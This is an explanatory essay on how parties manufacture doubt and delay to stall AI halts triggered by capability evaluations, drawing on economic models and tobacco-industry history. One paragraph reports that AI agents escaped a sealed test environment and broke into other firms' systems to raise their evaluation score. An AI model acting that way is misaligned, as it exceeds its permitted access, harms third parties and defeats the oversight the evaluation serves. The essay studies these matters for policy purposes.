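# Manufactured doubt and strategic delay in disputes over technical evidence of AI danger

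## What a dispute over evidence of AI danger is, and when doubt is manufactured

A dispute over evidence of AI danger is a disagreement about whether tests show that an AI system has become dangerous enough to restrict or stop. Many such disputes are honest, because AI systems are hard to measure, test results can often be read in more than one way, and a mistaken decision to stop can waste years of work and a great deal of money. But people who would lose from a stop have a reason to keep the question open whether or not they believe their own objections, because work usually continues during the dispute. Makers of cigarettes, leaded gasoline and fossil fuels learned decades ago that prolonging a dispute can delay restrictions, and governments have learned the same in international bodies.

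### An invented laboratory

Suppose that a dozen governments build an AI laboratory together, as European states jointly run the particle physics laboratory CERN. The founders want the benefits of advanced AI but fear a system that could improve itself faster than people can follow. So they write a stopping rule into the charter: if a model can complete at least half of a set of month-long AI research projects without human help, all further training stops until the members agree on safeguards.

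That level of ability, half of the projects, is a *capability threshold*, the level at which a rule requires safeguards, a review or a halt. To learn whether a model has reached it, somebody must run an *evaluation*, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The *assessor* is the person or body that judges the evidence and reports a finding, here a panel of scientists appointed by the member states. If the panel officially concludes that the model has reached the threshold, its conclusion is a *crossing finding*. A *halt* is a binding stop to training or deploying an AI system, ordered under an agreement or a law. A company that suspends its own training for two weeks has only paused, because nobody ordered it to stop and it can resume when it likes.

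Suppose the panel sets the model forty projects. The model completes 23 of them, or 57.5%, and the panel reports that it has crossed the threshold. A week later, the laboratory's chief engineer points out that solutions to eight of the projects were on the public internet before training began, so the model may have memorised them. The model completed all eight of those projects. Without them, its score is 15 out of 32, or about 47%, which is below the threshold.

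The engineer is right about the eight projects, and the objection is serious enough to reverse the finding. It is less clear what should happen next. The panel could write eight new projects and run them within three weeks, with training suspended in the meantime. Or the member states could appoint a commission to review the whole testing method and report in nine months, while training continues. The objection supports either course, but the nine-month review gives those who want to keep training most of what they want, even if the commission eventually upholds the panel. Much depends on who has the *burden of proof*, the duty to supply the evidence, because that party loses if the question stays open.

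In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. One could argue that any score from such a run is void because the agents did not take the test as its designers intended, or that no score was needed because breaking into two companies proves the ability being tested. Both arguments are reasonable, and a charter that mentioned only scores would leave the assessor to choose between them.

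### Who loses by a halt, and who gains by a false alarm

The developers lose first, because their project stops while competitors outside the agreement keep going. OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Axios described the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by pressing on, no matter what the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they all held back.

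Investors with a financial stake in the next AI model may not oppose every form of restraint. In late November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve its successor. Parekh (2026) noted in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading. This is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading in a newly listed stock, and a short delay chosen by the company is much milder than an open-ended order to stop.

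Member states have their own interests at stake. A state that is ahead in AI could lose its lead to countries outside the agreement, while one that is catching up would have the gap frozen before it could close it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) describes countries as having a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A government without that confidence has a motive to dispute a finding that a threshold has been crossed, even when its own scientists accept the finding.

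Some parties also benefit from false alarms. If the panel wrongly halts the joint laboratory, a rival company outside it gains customers and time, and a member state that lags behind might vote for a finding it does not believe. Even a front-runner could gain if new rules made it harder for others to overtake it. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf was asking whether the industry should police itself, and his point did not depend on doubting Amodei's sincerity.

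Interests are a poor guide to what people say about AI danger. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). All five companies profit from AI, so a crude reading of their interests would have put them on the same side.

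### Manufactured doubt and strategic delay

*Manufactured doubt* is uncertainty that a party with a stake produces or exaggerates in order to prevent or postpone a decision. *Strategic delay* is the use of a dispute or a procedure to gain time, whatever the outcome. The two often occur together, but not always. For example, a member state can gain weeks by insisting that a panel's report be translated into six languages before anyone may discuss it, without casting doubt on anything in the report.

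Historians and public health researchers developed these ideas long before anyone applied them to AI. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later headed the US workplace safety agency, took the title of his book *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) from a tobacco executive's memo. Robert Proctor, a historian of science who has written at length about the cigarette industry, introduced the word "agnotology" for the study of ignorance and how people produce it. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced similar tactics through the American debates on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Their observation that "any evidence can be denied by parties sufficiently determined" applies especially to forecasts of danger.

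*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies the argument to AI. Drawing on Oreskes and Conway, it describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry promotes biased science to cast doubt on a risk and then says publicly that there is not yet enough evidence to act. Its AI examples include a 2024 letter in which members of the US Congress opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The paper places a passage from that letter beside 1965 congressional testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, blacks out the subjects, and invites readers to guess which is which.

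The guessing game is effective, but it can't show whether doubt is sincere, because someone who sincerely thought the evidence weak would use much the same words as someone paid to say so. Casper and colleagues partly concede this. They describe the people who call for evidence-based AI policy as a diverse group and warn against judging them from quotations out of context. Their better argument is that demanding strong evidence before regulating makes that evidence harder to get. Many of the rules under debate would require companies to disclose information or submit to scrutiny. If legislators refuse to pass such rules until the evidence of danger is strong, they cut off one of the main ways of getting evidence, and the lack of it then looks like a reason to wait longer.

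Manufacturing doubt does not require anyone to lie. In an essay for Project Syndicate, Michaels described experts in "product defense", whom manufacturers hire to search every unwelcome study for flaws and inconsistencies. These experts often call the evidence linking a product to a disease inconclusive rather than deny the link. Since studies of human disease always leave some uncertainty, they can usually find a real flaw. Attention then shifts from dealing with the hazard to criticizing the research, and the expense of protecting people can be put off for years.

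A true objection can delay a decision as well as a false one, and often better, because nobody can refute it. The chief engineer's eight projects are an example. Outsiders can seldom prove the engineer's motive, so it helps to ask instead whether the answer to the objection could change the decision, and what happens while people look for that answer.

Michaels's favourite case shows why the distinction matters. In September 1854 the London physician John Snow mapped the homes of cholera victims, traced the outbreak to one source of drinking water and recommended removing the handle from its pump. London's officials did not yet know of the bacterium responsible. Michaels credits the removal with preventing hundreds of deaths, but Snow was less sure, since cases were already falling. His doubt is a fair objection to the story, but it would have been a terrible reason to leave the handle on,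 because removing it cost almost nothing. Halting a laboratory is expensive, so objections to a crossing finding deserve a proper hearing, but that does not mean training should continue until the hearing ends.

### Rules and proposals as of December 2026

No international agreement now in force obliges anyone to stop training or deploying an AI system when it reaches a stated level of ability. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework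 within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would mean agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A halt rule like the joint laboratory's would need an agreed threshold and an agreed test, and governments have yet to settle either.

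The United States has come closer to stopping a system on its own authority. According to ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of one class of Anthropic models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to withhold a release temporarily. ARI called the result a de facto licensing scheme. Both steps concerned deployment and came from a single government. In September, President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord that provides for internal monitoring, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

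Researchers have sketched what a binding rule might look like. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal to tie pauses to evaluation results, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Experts who agree on this could still disagree about which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Oversight would be triggered by an amount of computing power, which is easier to measure than an AI's abilities, though the institutes would still have to judge the risk. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from being built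 at all. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and say they are not experts in international law.

The proposals that drew the most attention in 2026 came from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that without early groundwork, companies and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to do it by much worse means.

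On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a plan for US legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and measures to pace development at the frontier. Parekh reported that the speed limit would be a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

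The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin observed that they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

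## What each month of delay is worth

A party can lose a dispute and still profit from it, because the disputed activity usually goes on paying while the argument lasts, as leaded gasoline did for its additive's maker, Ethyl. The reasoning fits in one line. Disputing pays when

v × T > c + q × F

where v is the party's monthly gain from carrying on, T the number of months gained, c the cost of the dispute, q the chance of a penalty and F the size of that penalty.

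### A dispute that the company expects to lose

Suppose a company has the right to sell whatever the joint laboratory trains. The figures here are invented. Each extra month of training is worth $40 million to the company, so training through the nine-month review is worth $360 million. The review would cost the company $30 million in experts, lawyers and rival tests. There is also a 20% chance that the member states would later fine it $500 million for obstruction, which is an expected fine of $100 million. After these costs, the company comes out $230 million ahead on average.

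That calculation doesn't include the company's chance of winning, so the company could want the review even if it were certain that the commission would uphold the panel.

The member states would have to threaten a fine of more than $1.65 billion to make the review unprofitable by fines alone. If the chance of a fine were 5% instead of 20%, they would have to threaten more than $6.6 billion. A low chance is realistic, because the objection about the leaked projects was true. The member states could also shorten the dispute. At the same cost and risk, the company loses money on any dispute shorter than three and a quarter months.

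Now suppose the charter suspends training until the dispute ends, and talks on safeguards cannot start before then. Each month of argument adds a month to the halt, so v becomes a loss of $40 million. A nine-month review would cost the company $360 million in lost training plus $30 million in fees, and no company that expected to lose would pay that. A company that expected to win might, because a successful objection lifts the halt. If lifting it were worth $1 billion, the nine-month review would make sense only to a company that put its chance of success above 39%, even without any fine. A three-week retest would be worth trying at about 6%, so an honest objector has good reason to ask for the quick test.

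The suspension also changes who wants delay, because v is now positive for a competitor outside the agreement. If talks on safeguards can continue during the dispute, the company's own v is close to zero rather than negative, because the halt would have lasted that long anyway. Procedural rules on delay mostly work by changing v, T or F, and their effect depends on details such as who is bound by the suspension and whether talks can continue.

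In *Innovation, information, lobby and tort law under uncertainty*, the economists Jacob and Orset derive a similar condition for a firm that has privately tested its own product. If the test suggests danger, the firm can give the regulator the result and lose its licence, or call the test inconclusive and keep selling. The regulator knows that some tests are inconclusive, so it suspects nothing. A court can fine the firm for hiding the result, but only after an accident and if it finds enough evidence.

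The firm in this model hides the result unless the fine exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the firm's net gain from staying on the market divided by the chance that an accident happens and the court finds out, adjusted slightly because the fine comes later. With an accident risk of 40% and the paper's simulation values, which include a 25% chance of detection, the net gain is 28 units and the threshold is about 311, or eleven times the gain. Fines that depend on an accident work especially poorly for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, since the company might be unable to pay, or nobody might be in a position to collect.

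### Why an industry may argue hardest just before it stops

A dispute causes delay only if it persuades somebody. *Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) models an industry whose pollution may or may not be harmful. Scientists run experiments, each more likely to be right than wrong, and update the probability of harm by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. The industry can pay for reports that the pollution is harmless. Citizens cannot tell these reports from science, so they count each one as another independent experiment. The "benevolent but populist" government sets the pollution limit that would be best if the citizens' belief were correct.

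If scientists think harm has probability p and the industry pays for m reports, the citizens' belief is

p / (p + (1 − p) × I^m)

where I is the chance that an experiment is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Each report therefore divides the citizens' odds of harm by I. In the paper's worked example experiments are right 64.7% of the time, which makes I about 1.83.

In that example, the industry does nothing when scientists put the probability of harm below 30%, because the regulation it faces is too mild to be worth fighting. Above 30%, it pays for just enough reports to hold the citizens' belief at 30%. By the formula, that takes about 1.4 reports' worth of effort when scientists put the probability at 50%, five at 90% and seven at 97%. Beyond 97%, the industry stops, and the citizens' belief jumps from 30% to the scientists' level.

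The abrupt stop comes from how belief responds to evidence. A single industry report lowers citizens' belief to about 35% when scientists are at 50%, but only to about 95% when scientists are at 97%, which hardly changes the regulation. At that point the first few reports are almost worthless unless the industry pays for the rest, so it must choose between a full campaign and none, and it stops once the full campaign costs more than it saves. Bramoullé and Orset suggest that this could help explain the long lags between scientific consensus and serious regulation, and the sudden reversals in industries' official positions on tobacco and climate change.

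Over most of the range in this model, the industry spends more as scientists become more convinced, so a large number of reassuring studies is poor evidence that the science is weak. Better experiments do not necessarily help. They bring scientists closer to the truth, but they also make each industry report more persuasive, because citizens give those reports as much credit as the scientists' own.

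When scientists start out 90% sure of harm, welfare under the populist government is about 10% of what it would be under a government that followed the scientists. If an independent agency decides how much research to fund, the figure rises to about 53%. The agency funds far more research than would otherwise be worthwhile, to move scientists' belief out of the range in which the industry can exploit their uncertainty.

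Several assumptions limit the model. Citizens never learn to discount the industry's reports, an assumption Bramoullé and Orset defend partly by pointing to journalists who give both sides equal space. No environmental group counters the industry's campaign, and the industry cannot lobby the government directly. Bramoullé and Orset suspect that if it could, direct lobbying would rise sharply when the public campaign ended. For an AI agreement, the people to persuade might be ministers voting on a panel's report rather than citizens, and ministers can hire advisers. The model also leaves out the passage of time, so it can predict the level of scientific belief at which an industry will give up, but not how many months that will take.

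### Discrediting the people who report the danger

Doubt can also work on a policymaker who recognizes it as manufactured. In Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's *Merchants of Doubt* (2016), a paper that shares its title with Oreskes and Conway's book, a firm can attack the credibility of the group that reports the science without disputing the science itself.

The game has four stages. First, an expert group learns whether a harm is severe or mild. The firm may then publish an investigation into the group's bias. Next, the group decides whether to lobby, which reduces its payoff, and the policymaker revises its beliefs. Finally, the policymaker decides whether to act and how strictly. A moderate group lobbies only if the harm is severe, so its lobbying is evidence that the harm is severe. A radical group lobbies whatever it has learned. The policymaker doesn't know which kind of group it faces,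 and making any policy, however mild, reduces its payoff by a fixed amount.

In the paper's example, the policymaker starts with a 10% estimate that the group is radical. The firm rigs its investigation so that it always labels a radical group "radical" and labels a moderate group "radical" half the time. The investigation therefore returns a "radical" verdict 55% of the time. After that verdict, the policymaker has to raise its estimate to about 18%, even though it knows about the rigging and fully accounts for it.

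That small shift can be enough to prevent regulation. Suppose that severe and mild harm are equally likely and that the policymaker acts only if it is at least 87% sure the harm is severe (both figures are invented). Without the investigation, the group's lobbying makes the policymaker 91% sure, so it acts. After a verdict of "radical", the same lobbying makes it only 85% sure, so it does nothing. The firm is taking a risk, because after a verdict of "moderate" the policymaker trusts the group completely and imposes the strictest policy. But the risk is worth taking for the firm, since the chance of any policy falls from 55% to 22.5% and more than half of all severe harms go unregulated.

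The firm can gain from a rigged investigation only if acting carries a fixed cost for the policymaker. Without one, the policymaker would respond to a little more doubt with a slightly milder policy, and the firm would gain nothing, because the verdict of "moderate" would make policy stricter by enough to cancel the benefit. With a fixed cost, doubt can lead the policymaker to do nothing. If the fixed cost is so high that the policymaker would never act, the firm has no need to rig the investigation. A halt seems a natural target for this tactic, since even a short one idles expensive staff and hardware, and a hesitant council has no cheap version to adopt instead.

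Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon also let the firm found a think tank, which testifies separately about the harm and may or may not be honest. This leaves the policymaker better off than hearing from the expert group alone, because two imperfect sources provide more information than one. They conclude that the firm benefits too, even when acting is free for the policymaker. That is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the firm dislikes variation in policy, because the think tank makes policy vary more without changing its average strictness. The result about discrediting experts does not depend on this step.

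The result depends on a demanding promise by the firm to publish its investigation whatever the verdict, and a party manufacturing doubt would usually do the opposite. The analysis also assumes that the expert group is never mistaken about the harm and cannot answer the investigation. A panel evaluating an AI system can be wrong, which gives critics real errors to point to, but it can also reply to them and build up a record. As in Bramoullé and Orset's model, the outcome is a weaker policy or none, and the analysis does not measure the value of each month of delay.

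### How much AI could change during a dispute

In AI, a few months can make a great deal of difference. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the testers mostly pay professionals to do each task and average their successful times. They then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures and find the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. A model usually finishes a task much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

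Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8, 3.2 or 10 during a dispute lasting 3, 6 or 12 months. METR's earlier long-run estimate was one doubling every six to seven months, and the table shows the difference this makes.

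| Length of dispute | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

The growth rate is more certain than any one model's time horizon. In METR (2026), a member of the team that developed the measure stressed that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 10% change in a 3.6-month doubling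 time would put a year's growth between about 8 and 13 times.

A tenfold longer horizon does not mean a tenfold more capable system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

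Results on real work are weaker too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the extrapolations imply. If so, the factors in the table overstate how much horizons would grow during a dispute.

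The growth factors are a rough guide to how out of date a test result may be by the time a dispute about it ends. But even a perfect time horizon would not measure danger, which depends on which tasks a model can do, who has access to it, what safeguards surround it and how it behaves when nobody is checking. A model that gives dangerous help with a weapon might have a shorter horizon than one that is harmless because it is kept in a sealed laboratory. METR's tasks are also mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be far shorter. On visual computer use, METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter.

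This is a serious problem for the joint laboratory, which may have trained a much more capable model by the time the nine-month commission reports. If the commission upholds the panel's finding, anyone who wants to continue can object that the finding applies to an obsolete model. The panel must then test the new model, and the dispute can start over. If the commission instead accepts the corrected score of 47%, the members can infer little from it about whether the new model is below the threshold.

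AI may speed up training more than it speeds up checking. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models have improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this work, so the gap may close. Until then, people will have to do much of the work of replacing disputed test questions.

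Rapid progress may also make later months of a dispute worth more than earlier ones. The inequality treats v, the monthly gain, as constant. If v grew in proportion to the time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, nine months of continued training would be worth about as much as 24 months at the starting rate. Commercial value may not grow as fast as the horizon, but any growth in v makes a long dispute more attractive than a constant v would imply.

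### What a month is worth to a state

A state can also make money from AI, but when it competes with other states, its v is mainly *relative position*, meaning how much it gains or avoids losing against rivals in a month. Suppose a country leads its nearest rival by six months. If it halts for nine months while the rival continues at the same pace, it ends up three months behind. If it disputes the finding and continues training for those nine months, it keeps its lead.

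If the rival halts as well, their relative positions stay roughly the same, and v falls towards zero. If the country thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is secretly continuing, a nine-month halt reduces its expected lead by 2.7 months, nearly half. Better verification would lower v even if nobody changed the rules on disputes.

Members of the same joint laboratory can have different values of v. If the halt covers only the laboratory, a member with a strong AI industry of its own may gain on the others while the laboratory is idle. A member that relies on the laboratory for access to advanced AI falls behind and has more reason to dispute the finding. The states with the weakest national programmes could therefore object most strongly.

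The right-hand side of the inequality is often small for a state. It already employs the diplomats and scientists who would conduct the dispute, and a fine that would hurt a company may mean little to a government. Losing access to the laboratory's models or computing power would be a more serious penalty because it would directly affect the state's relative position. But the other members would have to agree to impose it, and they may hesitate to drive out a country that could then train models without any agreed limits.

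## Tobacco and the funding of research that keeps a question open

Economic models can explain the incentive to delay, but they explain little about how people do it. The cigarette companies are the best case to study, because lawsuits forced them to hand over their internal papers. The US government sued them for racketeering in 1999, and after a nine-month trial Judge Gladys Kessler set out more than 4,000 findings of fact in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). The Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Supreme Court brief, quotes many of them. The government was defending its own victory and chose passages that suited it, but the companies' lawyer had told the appeal court that they were not challenging any finding of fact.

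### Forty years of an "open question"

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's highest-circulation magazine, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year, researchers at Sloan-Kettering reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. On 14 December 1953, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the heads of almost every major American cigarette maker except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They agreed that none of them would compete by implying that its own cigarettes were less risky. Advertising a safer cigarette would have meant conceding that the others were dangerous.

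The companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, and on 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said nobody had proved that smoking caused lung cancer, that they believed their products were not injurious to health, and that the question needed more research, which they promised to fund. Kessler called this the "open question" position and found that the industry held it for more than forty years. She also found that the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke by the time the advertisement appeared.

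Finding carcinogens in smoke does not prove that smokers get cancer from it, and Kessler accepted that scientists reached no consensus until 1964. So the claim that the link was unproven was at least arguable in January 1954. It became indefensible over the next ten years, but the companies kept making it in much the same words. An objection that starts as a fair reading of the evidence can become manufactured doubt just because the people making it never update it.

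The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run the promised research. Its booklet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, went to 176,800 American doctors, according to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*. Hill and Knowlton also helped a journalist prepare a magazine article called "Smoke Without Fear", then sent more than 350,000 reprints to other journalists.

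The committee supported some excellent research, including that of Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His findings were important, and they also helped the cigarette companies, because every other cause of lung cancer made it easier to dispute the role of smoking.

Company lawyers directed a second stream of money through what the industry called special projects and special accounts. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, a 1995 study of leaked papers, found that scientific merit played little part in choosing these projects. The companies then cited the results as the work of disinterested scientists. They completely hid their involvement in other organizations. Indoor Air International presented itself as a learned society, but Philip Morris and British American Tobacco paid for it, and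 a law firm ran it and handled all the bills so that none could be traced to the industry.

The campaign's best-known line, "Doubt is our product", comes from a nine-page proposal written in 1969. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* traces it to the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The proposal is in that company's collection in the tobacco document archive, beside a memo in which its executive vice president, John Burgard, ordered the project. The author is unknown, though SourceWatch's educated guess is Robert Pittman, a brand supervisor. The proposal was for Kool advertisements with text about smoking and disease printed alongside, which the company later tested on focus groups.

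The memo is weaker evidence of bad faith than its fame suggests. The first objective on a list filed next to it is to remove "the false conviction that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer", so the people behind the project at least wrote as if the doubters were right. The memo was also a pitch for an advertising campaign, written fifteen years after the industry had settled on its strategy.

In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, told the institute's president that the industry had relied on one "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years, according to SourceWatch. The strategy included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging objective research as the only way to settle the matter. Panzer was describing strategic delay, with the call for more research as one of its tools.

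### When the companies knew, and when governments acted

In July 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, assessed how a forthcoming report by the US Surgeon General might damage the industry. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats this as proof that top executives knew of the dangers by the early 1960s. The Surgeon General published the report in January 1964 and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The first warnings appeared on American cigarette packs in 1966, twelve years after the Frank Statement. Broadcast advertising was banned in 1971, and Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes until 2009.

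The campaign can't be blamed for all of that delay, because regulation might have been slow even without it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) points out that smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and that the companies gave generously to politicians.

The campaign was cheap for an industry of that size. The companies together paid the Tobacco Institute more than $600 million over four decades, or roughly $15 million a year.

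The penalty from the racketeering case was small too. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding that the manufacturers had conspired for fifty years to deceive the public. But it refused to make them surrender their past profits, because the racketeering law lets courts only prevent and restrain future violations. The companies had to publish corrections, stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar", and keep their documents open to the public. They did pay heavily to settle other lawsuits, agreeing in 1998 to give the states more than $200 billion over 25 years. That settlement came 44 years after the Frank Statement, when the executives who planned the campaign had long since retired.

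The appeal judges also held that a half-truth can be fraud if the speaker intends it to mislead. To prove intent, the government needed evidence of what senior executives knew when they made or approved each statement, and it had nearly 14,000 exhibits. Few people disputing an AI evaluation will leave a written record like that, at least not one that becomes public in time.

### Does funding predict conclusions?

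In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995, all summarising more or less the same research. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 reviews (13%) by other authors.

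The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were therefore 29 to 2 among affiliated authors and 10 to 65 among the rest, a ratio of about 94. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds ratio was 88.4. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, largely because only two affiliated reviews reached the opposite conclusion. But even its lower bound is a large effect, and no other factor they tested predicted the conclusion.

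This doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated if they had taken industry funding or taken part in industry activities, and the industry may have sought out people who already thought passive smoking was harmless. Either way, policymakers face a literature with more reassuring reviews than it would have contained without the industry.

The philosophers Holman and Bruner call this second route "industrial selection". In their example, which Weatherall and colleagues retell, drug companies sold medicines for irregular heartbeats in the hope of preventing deaths from heart disease. Some researchers tested whether the drugs steadied the heartbeat and found that they did. Others later measured deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. The industry had funded the first kind of study but not the second, and nobody had needed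 to falsify or even withhold a result.

Tobacco is an extreme case, but similar patterns appear in other industries. *Strategies to expand corporate autonomy*, a survey of earlier reviews, reports that studies funded by makers of sugary drinks were significantly more likely than independent studies to find no link with obesity or diabetes.

Anyone repeating Barnes and Bero's analysis with AI evaluations would have to look beyond funding. A developer can reward a friendly evaluator with early access to a model, free computing power or an invitation to test the next one. An evaluator who has received no money from a developer might still be unable to work without its cooperation. The heart drug example also suggests recording each evaluator's choice of test along with its conclusion.

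### Doubt made from true statements

*Manufacturing doubt* (Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2022) reports five randomised trials of whether real industry messages change what the public believes about the risks of alcohol, tobacco, fossil fuels and sugary drinks. Each respondent read one short message with its source hidden; 3,284 people saw a message from an industry-sponsored body and 3,297 saw one from an independent body. They then said whether they were certain that the product increased a particular risk, uncertain, or certain that it did not.

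People who had read an industry message had 60% higher odds of being uncertain or wrongly certain that there was no risk (odds ratio 1.60, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.99). The effect was largest among people who said they knew little about the subject (odds ratio 2.24) and smallest among those who rated themselves very knowledgeable (odds ratio 1.28, interval 1.03 to 1.60). The interval for the very knowledgeable group is still just above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

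A hostile blog post, *Behold the merchants of doubt!* (2022), objects that many of the industry messages were true. One, from Drinkaware, a British charity funded by the drinks industry, listed other risk factors for breast cancer, such as age and family history, and the page it came from said plainly that alcohol also raises the risk. One of the independent messages read "Alcohol is a Group 1 Carcinogen. Like Tobacco." That is correct, but the classification ranks the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk, so the message would probably mislead most readers.

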